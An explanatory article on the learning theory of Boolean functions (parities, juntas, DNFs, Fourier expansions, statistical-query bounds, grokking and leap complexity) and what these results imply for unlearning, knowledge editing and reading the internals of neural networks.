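# What the theory of learning Boolean functions implies for unlearning, editing and interpreting neural networks

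## What are parities, juntas and DNFs, and what is a safety edit?

A Boolean function is a rule that takes a fixed number of two-valued inputs and returns a two-valued output. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2014) explains that in learning theory such a function can stand for a concept with n yes-or-no attributes. A small neural network can learn many of these functions from examples. Because the functions are simple, researchers can often work out beforehand which intermediate results the network should compute, then look inside to see whether it does. Researchers in AI safety therefore use Boolean functions to test ways of removing, changing or reading what a trained network has learnt.

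### Three families of functions

Each input bit is +1 or -1, and by convention +1 stands for true. (O'Donnell mostly uses -1 for true, which only changes some signs.) For example, the majority function on three bits outputs +1 when at least two of the bits are +1. Three bits have eight possible combinations, so a table of eight rows defines the function completely. A function on thirty bits needs about a billion rows. A learner sees only a sample of them, and how much it can infer from them depends on the function's structure, so theorists study families of functions with similar structure.

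A parity is the product of a fixed subset of the bits. With four bits, x1x2x4 is a parity on three of them. On the input (+1, -1, +1, -1), its value is (+1)(-1)(-1) = +1. Flipping any one of x1, x2 or x4 always flips the output, while flipping x3 never changes it. A parity on two bits is XOR (exclusive or), because x1x2 is -1 exactly when the two bits differ.

A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of its n input bits. The name fits O'Donnell's picture of a Boolean function as a voting rule, because in a junta a few voters decide the outcome and the other votes have no effect. The k bits are called relevant, meaning that flipping any one of them changes the output on at least one input. The parity x1x2x4 is a 3-junta, and so is a selector on four bits that returns x1 when x3 is +1 and x2 when x3 is -1, and ignores x4.

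A DNF, short for disjunctive normal form, is an OR of clauses, where each clause is an AND of inputs or their negations. A four-bit example is

(x1 AND NOT x2) OR (x3 AND x4),

which is true on seven of the sixteen inputs. People often state rules this way: refuse the loan if the applicant has no income, or if the applicant has defaulted before and offers no security. The problem of learning an unknown DNF goes back to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant that opened the modern field of computational learning theory. Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues (2025), in *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries*, call it one of the field's most notorious problems. For DNFs with few clauses they give the first improvement on the running time of a 1992 algorithm, and both algorithms may ask for the function's value at inputs of their own choosing. A network that trains on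 random examples has no such privilege.

Every Boolean function has a DNF, but the DNF may be very large, and parities are the standard example. If a clause in a DNF for a k-bit parity left out one of the k bits, flipping that bit would change the parity but leave the clause true, so the clause would be wrong on one of the two inputs. Every clause must therefore fix all k bits, so it covers only one of their 2^k settings. Half of the settings make the parity true, so the DNF needs 2^(k-1) clauses, which is four for three bits and 524,288 for twenty.

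### The Fourier expansion

The parities have another use, as building blocks for everything else. Every Boolean function has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of parities:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all subsets S of the inputs and χ_S(x) is the product of the bits in S. (For the empty subset the product is 1.) This is the Fourier expansion, and the number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of f on S. To compute it, multiply f(x) by χ_S(x) and average over all inputs. If f takes the values +1 and -1, this average is the share of inputs on which f and the parity agree, minus the share on which they disagree. A Fourier coefficient is in this sense a correlation. The tool is in current use well beyond Boolean logic: *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) sets out the same expansion for work on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

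Two bits are enough to see why the expansion matters for learning.

| x1 | x2 | Parity x1x2 | AND, valued 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| +1 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| -1 | +1 | -1 | 0 |
| -1 | -1 | +1 | 0 |

The parity x1x2 is its own Fourier expansion, with a single nonzero coefficient of 1 on the subset {x1, x2}. Its correlation with x1 is the average of the parity column multiplied by the x1 column. The products are +1, -1, +1 and -1, which average to zero. The same holds for x2, so someone who knows only one of the bits can predict the parity no better than chance.

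Now the AND. The expression (1 + x1)/2 equals 1 when x1 is +1 and 0 when x1 is -1, so the AND of the two bits is the product of two such factors:

((1 + x1)/2) · ((1 + x2)/2) = (1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2)/4.

Here the single-variable terms x1 and x2 each have a coefficient of 1/4, so either bit alone gives some information about the answer. If x1 is -1, the answer is 0, and if x1 is +1, the answer is 1 half the time.

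The contrast needs two qualifications. First, the hint from an AND gets weaker as the AND gets longer. An AND of k bits has k factors, so every coefficient is 1/2^k, which is less than a thousandth for ten bits. That is still more than a parity gives, since a k-bit parity has zero correlation with every other parity, including those on k-1 of its own bits. Second, these averages treat all inputs as equally likely. If each bit is instead independently +1 three quarters of the time, x1x2 multiplied by x1 is still x2, but its average is now 1/2, so single bits give some information about the parity. Real data are rarely uniform, so a theorem about parities on uniform inputs may not hold for them.

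A function can also fall between the two cases. The selector that returns x1 or x2 according to x3 has the expansion (x1 + x2 + x1x3 - x2x3)/2. The bits x1 and x2 each have a term of their own, but x3, which is just as relevant, appears only in products with x1 or x2.

### A network that computes them

A two-layer ReLU network has one layer of hidden neurons between its inputs and its output. Each hidden neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last step is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' outputs, plus another constant.

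Such a network has no trouble representing either two-bit function. A single neuron does for the AND: ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) is 1 when both bits are +1 and 0 otherwise. The parity takes two neurons, because

x1x2 = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(-x1 - x2) - 1.

When the bits agree, one of the neurons outputs 2 and the total is +1. When they differ, both output 0 and the total is -1. Small networks can therefore represent parities, so limited network size is not what makes parities hard to learn.

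Finding the weights is the hard part. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and computes the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors on the training examples. It then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to the weights lowers the loss fastest. It takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process thousands of times.

The link to Fourier coefficients is easiest to see in a network with no hidden layer, whose output is w1x1 + ... + wnxn. If all weights start at zero and the loss is half the average squared error, the first gradient step changes each weight wi by the step size times the correlation between the target and xi. This step changes every relevant weight when the target is an AND, but no weights when it is a parity on two or more bits. Hidden neurons help because the ReLU of a sum also correlates with products of several bits,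 but these correlations are weak for large k, which is why parities are hard for gradient descent to learn.

### Features, and neurons that mix them

A feature is a property of the input that a network computes and uses. In the hand-made AND network, "both bits are +1" is a feature, and one neuron computes it. Features are harder to define for networks trained on images or text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that people can understand, would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein model has found but chemists haven't. They loosely adopt the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that it is slightly circular. Defining features is much easier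 with a Boolean target, since one can write down the candidates.

Neurons and features need not match one to one. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites observations of such neurons in both artificial networks and brains, and concludes that single neurons are not the natural units for dividing up a network. Removing a polysemantic neuron to remove one feature also removes the neuron's other features.

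One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, an active feature interferes with its neighbours by making them look faintly active. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they are seldom active together and interfere little. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five,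 arranged as a pentagon.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, though it says superposition may cause some polysemantic neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that illustrates the difference. Random starting weights can put two features on the same neuron even when the network has more neurons than features. Superposition has been shown experimentally in small networks but remains a hypothesis for large language models, according to a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

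### Safety edits

A safety edit is a change to a trained model meant to remove or alter a capability, a fact or a behaviour. Three kinds matter most here.

Unlearning aims to remove the influence of part of the training data, called the forget set. The retain set is the data on which the model should perform as well as before. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines the retain set as the rest of the training data, and its reference point is the model that minimises the loss on that set.

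Knowledge editing changes one fact, such as the name a model gives for the head of a company, and should leave everything else unchanged. Barez and colleagues consider it a safety application of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms.

Pruning sets chosen weights to zero or deletes whole neurons. Engineers mostly do it to make models smaller, but they can also use it to remove the parts that an unwanted capability depends on.

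A toy example shows what can go wrong. A network can compute the DNF from earlier, (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (x3 AND x4), with two hidden neurons, ReLU(x1 - x2 - 1) for the first clause and ReLU(x3 + x4 - 1) for the second. The network adds their values, and any positive total counts as true. Suppose we want it to unlearn "x3 AND x4". Four of the sixteen inputs satisfy that clause, but one of them also satisfies the first clause and should stay true. So the forget set has three inputs and the retain set has thirteen.

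The edit can either delete the neuron for x3 and x4 or keep it and set its weight in the final sum to zero. The two edited networks give identical, correct answers on all sixteen inputs, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart. But the network that keeps the neuron still computes "x3 AND x4" on every input, and relearning (further training that restores the lost capability) requires restoring only that one weight. If the neuron was deleted, the detector has to be learned again.

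*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks because large models are too opaque for anyone to see whether supposedly erased knowledge persists in them. In a two-layer network, researchers can inspect the weights directly to see whether an unlearning method removed a concept or only inhibited its expression.

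Even here, "the right features are known" needs qualifying, because a function does not always determine its clauses. O'Donnell gives the example of a three-bit function that is true when the bits are in rising or falling order. He writes it with four clauses: the first two bits are 1; the last two are 0; the first is 0 and the last is 1; the first is 1 and the last is 0. The fourth is redundant, since any input that satisfies it also satisfies one of the others. A network could compute this function with or without a neuron for that clause, and an edit that removed such a neuron could leave every answer unchanged. Experimenters who know the function know which sets of clauses would be correct, but they still have to find out which set the network uses.

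They would know even less about a large language model. Nobody has a list of its correct features, its inputs are not fair coin flips, and no one can check an edit on every possible prompt. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own results that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and the same doubt applies to every experiment on a parity or a DNF. What must be true of a large model's features, its training data and the way it learnt for a result from a toy network to apply to it?

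## How does gradient descent find a parity?

Different parities are uncorrelated on uniform inputs, so a learner that guesses a set of bits and checks it against the labels scores 50% for every wrong guess, even one with all but one of the bits right. Yet small networks with ordinary random starting weights learn parities on a few bits. Theorists can now explain much of how, and the explanation matters to anyone who judges a model by its test scores during training.

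### The cost of learning from averages

Twenty random examples are normally enough to identify a parity of three bits out of fifty. There are 19,600 possible subsets of three, and a wrong subset predicts each label correctly only half the time, so twenty examples usually rule out all but the right one. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the relevant bits quickly. In 0/1 notation each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and the method needs about as many examples as there are bits.

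Gradient descent averages the gradient of the loss over many examples and updates the weights accordingly, rather than treating the examples as equations. The statistical query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1998, covers learners that rely on such averages. In each query, the learner chooses a function of the input and the label, with values between -1 and 1, and receives its average over the data with an error of up to τ.

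A single query can distinguish only a few parities from random labels. If a function takes values between -1 and 1, the squares of its Fourier coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of the coefficients can exceed τ. For every other parity, the learner may receive the same answer that random labels would give. A learner that makes T queries can therefore find an unknown k-bit parity only if T/τ² is at least of the order of n^k. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses this bound as its benchmark. With τ = 0.1, each query rules out at most 100 candidates, so finding three bits among fifty takes at least about 200 queries. Finding ten bits takes at least about 100 million, because there are about ten billion candidate subsets.

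With a constant level of noise, gradient descent therefore needs n^Ω(k) steps of computation on any architecture, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to k. One weight update can account for many of these steps, because updating a large network answers many queries at once. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) states the bound in terms of the number of weights r, the number of updates T, the gradient error τ and the probability of success δ. If rT/(τ²δ) is at most half the number of k-bit subsets, then for some parity, with probability at least 1-δ, the weights after T updates are statistically independent of the target. One can escape the bound by using a larger network, training for longer, using more data (which reduces τ), accepting a lower probability of success, or combining these.

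The claim about "any architecture" depends on the noise. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, show that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a random sample, can learn parities of any size if it runs exactly and starts from carefully chosen weights. Such a network in effect emulates another algorithm, and nobody trains networks this way in practice. They also trained a network with three hidden layers, starting from random weights, on images of a 13-by-13 grid with each square black or white at random. The network had to report whether the number of black squares was odd or even. As expected, it learnt its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

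### The first step of a single neuron

How does a network that starts at random get any hint of the relevant bits? Take one ReLU neuron with all its weights at 1 and no bias. As the loss, take minus the label times the neuron's output, which is low when the two agree. Let A(x) be 1 on inputs where the neuron is active and 0 elsewhere. When the neuron is active, its output changes with weight wi at the rate xi, so the average gradient on wi is

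-E[y · xi · A(x)],

where E is the average over all inputs and y is the product of the bits in the relevant set S.

If bit i is relevant, xi appears twice in y · xi and cancels because xi² = 1, leaving the product of the other k-1 relevant bits. If bit i is irrelevant, nothing cancels and the product has k+1 bits. The gradient is therefore, apart from its sign, a Fourier coefficient of the activation pattern A, of degree k-1 for a relevant bit and k+1 for an irrelevant one. Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between these coefficients the Fourier gap.

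With five bits and the target x1x2, we can count the coefficients by hand. The neuron is active when most bits are +1, which happens on 16 of the 32 inputs. For bit 1, we sum x2 over the active inputs, and for bit 3, we sum x1x2x3 over the same inputs.

| Number of bits at -1 | Active inputs | Sum of x2 | Sum of x1x2x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | -1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | -2 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | -2 |

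Dividing by 32 gives a correlation of 3/16 for bit 1 and -1/16 for bit 3. By symmetry, bit 2 also has 3/16, and bits 4 and 5 have -1/16. A gradient step of size η raises the first two weights to 1 + 3η/16 and lowers the other three to 1 - η/16. After this one step, the larger weights show which bits matter, even though one ReLU neuron can't compute XOR.

In longer inputs, the relevant bits stand out more in relative terms. The ratio between the two coefficients is (n-k)/(k-1), which is 3 here and 49 for a two-bit parity on 51 bits. But both coefficients shrink as n grows, and the larger one falls roughly as n^(-(k-1)/2). On 51 bits it is about 0.056 for a two-bit parity and 0.0011 for a four-bit one. The error in an average over m examples is of the order of 1/√m, so detecting these signals in the first gradient takes a few hundred examples for the two-bit parity and nearly a million for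 the four-bit one. In general, the number of examples needed grows as n^(k-1).

From this, Barak and colleagues prove that a whole network can learn a parity. Their theorem covers even k, starting weights of +1 or -1, a number of neurons that depends on k but not on n, and batches of about n^k examples. The first update includes enough weight decay (a pull of all weights towards zero) to erase the starting weights, so only the gradient remains. After this update, some of the neurons have nearly equal weights on the k relevant bits and weights close to zero on the others. These neurons have different biases and respond to the sum of the relevant bits, which determines the parity. Training the output weights is then a convex problem, which gradient descent solves reliably.

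In practice, networks also learn parities from Gaussian starting weights and from one example at a time, which the theorem doesn't cover. The same kind of proof for these cases would need lower bounds on the Fourier coefficients of many other activation patterns, and mathematicians don't have those bounds. Barak and colleagues computed the Fourier gaps by brute force for 15-bit inputs and found that random weights often gave gaps comparable to the majority function's.

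### Progress behind a flat curve

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. These included ordinary two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden neurons and single neurons with unusual activation functions. They varied the loss, the starting weights and the batch size (from 1 to 1,024 fresh examples per step). In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps for at least one learning rate. Small transformers and networks barely wide enough to represent the parity also succeeded, but needed batches of at least 16.

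Most of the training curves had a long plateau with the error near 50%, then a sudden drop. Several findings suggest that SGD was not searching at random until it found the answer. The most likely time for a random search to succeed is on its first try, but none of a million runs finished early. Runs from the same starting weights took about the same time even when they saw different examples. A random search would also speed up in proportion to the network's width, but widening a network to three million neurons gave no such speed-up. Training times grew roughly as a power of n that increased with k, close to what the SQ bound requires, though the exponent was higher on larger inputs.

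Barak and colleagues also analyse an artificial network simple enough to follow through the whole of training. It splits the inputs into k blocks with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum over each block, and multiplies the sums. On average over all inputs, the gradient is zero for the weight on each irrelevant bit, and the weight on each relevant bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the weights on the other relevant bits. Suppose k = 3 and all weights start at 1. The three relevant weights stay equal, and their shared value v grows at the rate v². After training time t, v = 1/(1-t), which doubles by t = 0.5 and becomes infinite at t = 1.

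The irrelevant bits act as noise. In a block of 101 bits, the 100 irrelevant ones add up to a random number of typical size 10, and v has to outgrow it. The formulas give these errors for three such blocks:

| Time t | Relevant weights v | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 49.3% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 47.2% |
| 0.92 | 12.5 | 23.8% |
| 0.96 | 25 | 1.8% |

At t = 0.6 the relevant weights are two and a half times their starting size, but the error has fallen by less than one percentage point. Barak and colleagues tested their networks on 8,192 inputs, which gives a sampling error of about half a point, so a change this small would hardly be detectable. They prove that for k of 3 or more, the share of training time that passes before the error falls below 49% approaches 100% as the blocks grow. This network has no randomness after the start, and the sudden drop in error comes from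 steady growth in the relevant weights.

For ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues looked for measures that show progress during the plateau. In plots of individual weights, those on the relevant bits gradually separate from the rest, and the loss falls only once they exceed all the irrelevant ones. A simpler measure is the largest change in any weight since the start of training. A consistent gradient moves a weight in proportion to the number of steps, while random noise moves it in proportion to the square root of that number. This measure distinguished training on a parity from training on noise while the loss was still flat, and it can be computed without knowing which bits are relevant. The paper offers it as an illustration and has no theory of how it should grow.

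The error doesn't always plateau. When the activation function was z^k instead of ReLU, the error of wide networks trained with large batches fell steadily from the beginning. Some networks found a three-bit parity among 50 bits even with 49% of the labels flipped. This is good evidence that they don't perform Gaussian elimination, which fails when labels are this noisy.

### Lucky neurons and small datasets

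Those experiments used fresh examples at every step. With a fixed dataset, the starting weights also affect how many examples the network needs. Edelman and colleagues analyse networks in which each hidden neuron starts with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen inputs and 0 on the rest. If those s inputs include all k relevant ones, training only has to separate them from the neuron's other s-k inputs, which takes about s^(k-1) examples instead of n^(k-1). For a four-bit parity among 50 bits and s = 10, that is roughly 1,000 examples instead of 125,000, leaving aside constants and an extra factor in the full theorem. About one neuron in 1,100 starts with all four relevant inputs among its ten. A layer of several thousand neurons will probably contain a few of these, and the whole network can then learn from the smaller dataset.

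They followed this up with about 200,000 training runs, on networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons and datasets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with less data and in fewer steps. When data are scarce, extra neurons can make up for missing examples. The three-million-neuron result looks different because fresh examples never ran out in that experiment, so a lucky neuron helped less.

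Near the smallest workable dataset, the networks showed grokking, in which they fitted the training examples early but began to predict new ones only much later. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied what changes inside a network at that later point. They trained networks of 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples of a three-bit parity among 40 bits. At regular intervals during training, they removed the neurons with the smallest weights one by one until the predictions changed. They call the remaining neurons the active subnetwork.

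The active subnetwork was large while the network only fitted its training data. When accuracy on new examples jumped, the subnetwork shrank to six neurons in three of the runs and eight in the other two. These neurons had been largely inactive earlier. Their weights began to grow rapidly just before the jump, while those of most other neurons shrank towards zero. Weight size therefore gave little early indication of which neurons would survive, and Merrill and colleagues could pick them out only because they knew which ones had.

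They suspect that the surviving neurons compute the parity as a DNF. Eight neurons can each detect one setting of the three bits, and a variant of this construction needs six. A different method needs only four, but no run ended with four. The match in neuron counts is suggestive, but it doesn't show what each neuron computes.

### How close can training get to the bound?

*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a form of gradient descent can meet the SQ bound, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on k. The method is sign SGD, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction the gradient indicates, modified to treat gradients smaller than a threshold as zero. The network has 2^Θ(k) neurons with the activation z^k, and it learns from about n^(k-1) examples using on the order of k log n updates.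 The earlier theorem by Barak and colleagues required about n² times as many examples.

The choice of activation does much of the work. The derivative of z^k has degree k-1, so it can't contain a product of k+1 bits, and the average gradient on an irrelevant bit is exactly zero. What remains on those weights is sampling noise, which the threshold and weight decay suppress. For k = 2, the finished network computes

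2(x1 + x2)² - 2(x1 - x2)² = 8x1x2,

with four neurons, two for each square. The result shows that gradient methods can reach the bound, but under special conditions: the activation has to match k, the starting weights are all +1 or -1, and the output weights never change.

Gradient descent can do much worse under ordinary conditions, and the SQ bound only partly explains why. The bound guarantees that each algorithm fails on some parity, but not that networks fail on a particular one, such as the parity of all the input bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explain this failure for two-layer ReLU networks that start from Gaussian weights and receive slight random noise at each step. For any fixed parity on k bits, such training needs a number of steps exponential in k before it learns anything useful. With Gaussian weights, the squared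 correlation between a neuron's activation pattern and the parity averages less than 6e^(-k/4). The gradients are therefore so small that the noise dominates, and the weights move almost as in a random walk.

This is compatible with the Fourier gap, because equal-sized starting weights are a special case with much larger coefficients. The theorem also concerns long parities. With 100 neurons, 2,000 inputs, noise of scale 1 and 1,000 steps, its conditions hold only from about 1,500 relevant bits upwards, so it does not apply to the three-bit parities in the experiments. It does establish that a flat curve sometimes means the network is making no progress.

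A network can need more neurons to find a parity than to store it. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) studies why by measuring a network's effective width, roughly the number of independent directions needed to approximate all its neurons' outputs. A thousand copies of one neuron have an effective width of 1. Once the k relevant bits are known, a width proportional to k is enough to represent the parity, whatever the input length n. To find those bits from gradients with error τ, the effective width must be at least of the order of n^(k-1)τ², up to logarithmic factors. (This figure ignores the signs of the weights; the bound that Singh and colleagues prove for signed weights is lower by a factor of n.) If N fresh examples reduce τ² to about 1/N, the product of width and examples has to reach about n^(k-1), so a narrow network can succeed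 if it trains on more examples.

Their experiments on three-bit parities give this limited support. With 5 to 11 input bits, the effective width summed over all training steps grew roughly as n², as predicted. Extra width kept speeding up the fit to the training data, but past a certain point it no longer brought good test accuracy sooner. However, the inputs are tiny, the networks have only two layers, and the link between training time and precision is an assumption, since the weights change while the examples accumulate. It is still an open question whether SGD is confined to SQ-style learning or can get more out of individual examples.

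### What a flat test score leaves open

Suppose a developer tests a model at intervals during training, and its score on some task stays at chance. This can happen when the relevant weights have already more than doubled, as in the block network, or when the weights are drifting aimlessly, as under the conditions of Shoshani and Shamir. The developer can't tell these cases apart from the score, so a feature may be forming even while the score is at chance. The score still fairly measures what the model can do at that moment, because a half-grown feature doesn't yet compute the parity. But it would be a mistake to infer that the model is far from acquiring the ability, or that a little more training is safe.

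*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a short proof that a smoothly improving quantity appears to jump suddenly if the test reports only whether it has passed a threshold. In such cases, it helps to record the quantity itself, such as the probability that the model gives to the right answer. This may not be enough for parities, because the loss is also flat even though it is not a pass-or-fail measure, and the evidence of progress was in the weights.

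Language models show related gaps between what they encode and what they output. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracks features through the training of Pythia, a family of small open language models. In the 160-million-parameter model, the longest-lived features settled while the loss was still above 5, and the loss ended at about 2.9. About 35% of these features were weakly active before training began, which resembles lucky neurons but doesn't show that the mechanism is the same. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026), a model that reuses its layers answered only 2.5% of new two-step questions correctly at one point in the study. At that same point, an internal signal of sensitivity to content scored 93.25, compared with 88.5 for a control. This is one observation, and the paper's interpretation of it is narrow.

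Looking inside a network can also mislead in the other direction. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) finds that early in pretraining, a language model's hidden states can encode distinctions that its outputs don't yet express. Someone who relied only on a probe (a small classifier trained on the hidden states) would overestimate what the model was about to do. Later in training, the outputs do express these distinctions on several tasks, so the problem mainly affects early checkpoints.

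None of these studies shows a large model developing a dangerous ability while its score stays flat. The parity results establish that gradient descent can make such hidden progress in small networks, with uniform inputs and a target the experimenters know. Parity is also an extreme case, because a network that uses only some of the relevant bits does no better than chance. Many functions have Fourier terms on just one or two bits, and a network that learns those early will show some improvement in its score long before it has learnt the whole function.

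## Which juntas are easy to learn, and in what order do their parts appear?

Most juntas are easier to learn than parities. For example, the selector that returns x1 or x2 depending on x3 correlates with both x1 and x2, so a learner can find those two bits first and x3 afterwards. How long a network takes to train depends largely on how many bits it has to find at once.

### The general junta problem

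In 1994, Avrim Blum posed the junta problem, which is to learn a function from random examples when it depends on only k unknown bits out of n. Brute force tries every set of k bits, which takes about n^k steps. Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio considered this the most important open question about learning from uniform random examples in *Learning Juntas* (2003). One reason is that a DNF with few clauses is almost indistinguishable from a junta on uniform random inputs, because long clauses are hardly ever true.

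The first algorithm to cut the exponent by a constant factor looks for a single relevant bit, fixes it at +1 and then at -1, and repeats the search on the two smaller functions. One of its two ways of finding a bit is to measure the correlation between the label and the parity of every small set of bits. If a correlation is not zero, every bit in that set is relevant. Checking all sets of up to t bits takes about n^t steps.

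The other way is to write the function in 0/1 notation as a polynomial modulo 2, where multiplication is AND and addition is XOR. For example, the smallest Fourier term of the five-bit function (x1 AND x2) XOR x3 XOR x4 XOR x5 has three bits, but its polynomial, x1x2 + x3 + x4 + x5, has at most two bits in each term. With 50 inputs, there are 1,275 possible terms of one or two bits. Each example gives a linear equation in their coefficients, so Gaussian elimination can find the polynomial.

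Mossel and colleagues prove that one of the two methods is always fairly fast. Suppose a function is true on exactly half of its inputs and has no Fourier terms on fewer than t bits. Unless it is a parity or the negation of one, its polynomial has degree at most k-t. Parities have degree 1, so they are easy to learn by solving the equations. A function that is not true on exactly half of its inputs always has a Fourier term on at most 2k/3 bits. Solving the equations takes about n^(ω(k-t)) steps, where ω is the exponent in N^ω, the time needed to multiply two N-by-N matrices. The two methods take equally long when t = ωk/(ω+1), so the whole algorithm takes about n^(ωk/(ω+1)) steps. With the best value of ω known in 2003, that was n^(0.704k).

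Gregory Valiant later reduced this to n^(0.6k) with an algorithm that *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes as the fastest current one. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie (A survey on Quantum learning for Classical concepts)* (2026) gives the same figure, which rises to n^(0.8k) when some labels are flipped at random. For ten relevant bits among 1,000, brute force takes about 10^30 steps, the 2003 algorithm about 10^21, and Valiant's about 10^18.

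In 2026 AI changed one ingredient of these bounds, the matrix multiplication exponent ω. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof that ω is at most 9/4, but no new junta algorithm. With ω = 9/4, the formula of Mossel and colleagues gives n^(0.692k), which is still slower than Valiant's algorithm. They had also pointed out that ω = 2 would lower their exponent to 2k/3, but in a November preprint OpenAI claimed that ω is exactly 9/4, which would rule that out. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that a computer has checked only part of the proof. According to 自由時報's *OpenAI宣稱解開半世紀數學難題！矩陣乘法指數確定為2.25* (2026), the claim covers every field, which includes arithmetic modulo 2. The new bound on ω helps more with noisy parities. *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) finds them in about n^(ωk/3)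 steps, which is now close to n^(0.75k).

We can infer little about neural networks from these algorithms, because the polynomial method requires exact equations and gradient descent works with averages. For learners that use only noisy averages, juntas as a class are as hard to learn as parities, since every k-bit parity is a k-junta.

Most individual juntas are much easier. If we pick a function of 20 bits at random, the chance that any of its 20 single-bit correlations is exactly zero is below 2%, though a typical correlation is only about 0.001. In a monotone function, where switching a bit from false to true never makes the output false, every relevant bit has a positive correlation with the output. Uneven inputs also help. Mossel and colleagues show that for almost every choice of biases, each relevant bit of every junta correlates with the output. These correlations can be tiny, however.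 If each bit is +1 with probability 0.51, a three-bit parity has a correlation of 0.0004 with each of its bits, which takes millions of examples to detect.

### Staircases and the leap

The product x1x2x3 and the sum x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 depend on the same three bits. (The sum takes values between -3 and 3, so it is not Boolean, but the theory also covers targets with more than two values.) In the sum, each term after the first adds one bit to the previous term, so a learner can find x1 from its correlation with the sum, then x2 from x1x2, and then x3 from x1x2x3. Functions whose terms form such chains have the staircase property.

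*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) relaxes this condition. A function has the merged-staircase property if its nonzero Fourier terms can be ordered so that each term contains at most one bit that no earlier term contains. The earlier bits may come from several terms. For example, x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1x2x3x4 has the property, but x1 + x1x2 + x3x4 does not, because x3x4 adds two new bits.

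The leap extends this to larger jumps. Let S1, ..., Sm be the sets of bits in the nonzero Fourier terms of f. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define

Leap(f) = min over orderings π of max over i of |S_π(i) \ (S_π(1) ∪ ... ∪ S_π(i-1))|.

For each ordering of the terms, we count the bits in each term that no earlier term contains, and take the largest count. The leap is the smallest such value over all orderings. The sum above has leap 1, and x1x2x3 alone has leap 3 because its only term contains three new bits. The function that is true when the middle one of three bits differs from both neighbours has leap 2. Its expansion is (1 - x1x2 - x2x3 + x1x3)/4, so the first nonconstant term adds two bits and the next adds the third.

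A single AND clause always has leap 1, because every subset of its bits has a nonzero coefficient. If we put the single bits first, each adds one new bit and the remaining terms add none. Negating an input only changes some signs. An OR of clauses can have a larger leap, however. XOR is the DNF (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x2), and its two clauses are

(1 + x1 - x2 - x1x2)/4 and (1 - x1 + x2 - x1x2)/4.

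They are never true together, so the OR is their sum, (1 - x1x2)/2. The single-bit terms have cancelled, and the leap is 2.

The leap describes how the amount of training needed grows with n while k stays fixed, so a function with leap 1 can still be hard to learn when k is large. For example, an AND of 20 bits is true on about one input in a million, so millions of random examples will include only a few positive ones.

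### Why small leaps are faster

Consider a neuron with very small weights. The average gradient that pushes up its weight on bit i is roughly a sum over the Fourier terms that contain bit i. Each term contributes its coefficient times the product of the neuron's weights on the other bits in the term. (This leaves out constants that depend on the activation function.) For the sum x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, the weights therefore grow at these rates:

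- w1 at 1 + w2 + w2w3
- w2 at w1 + w1w3
- w3 at w1w2

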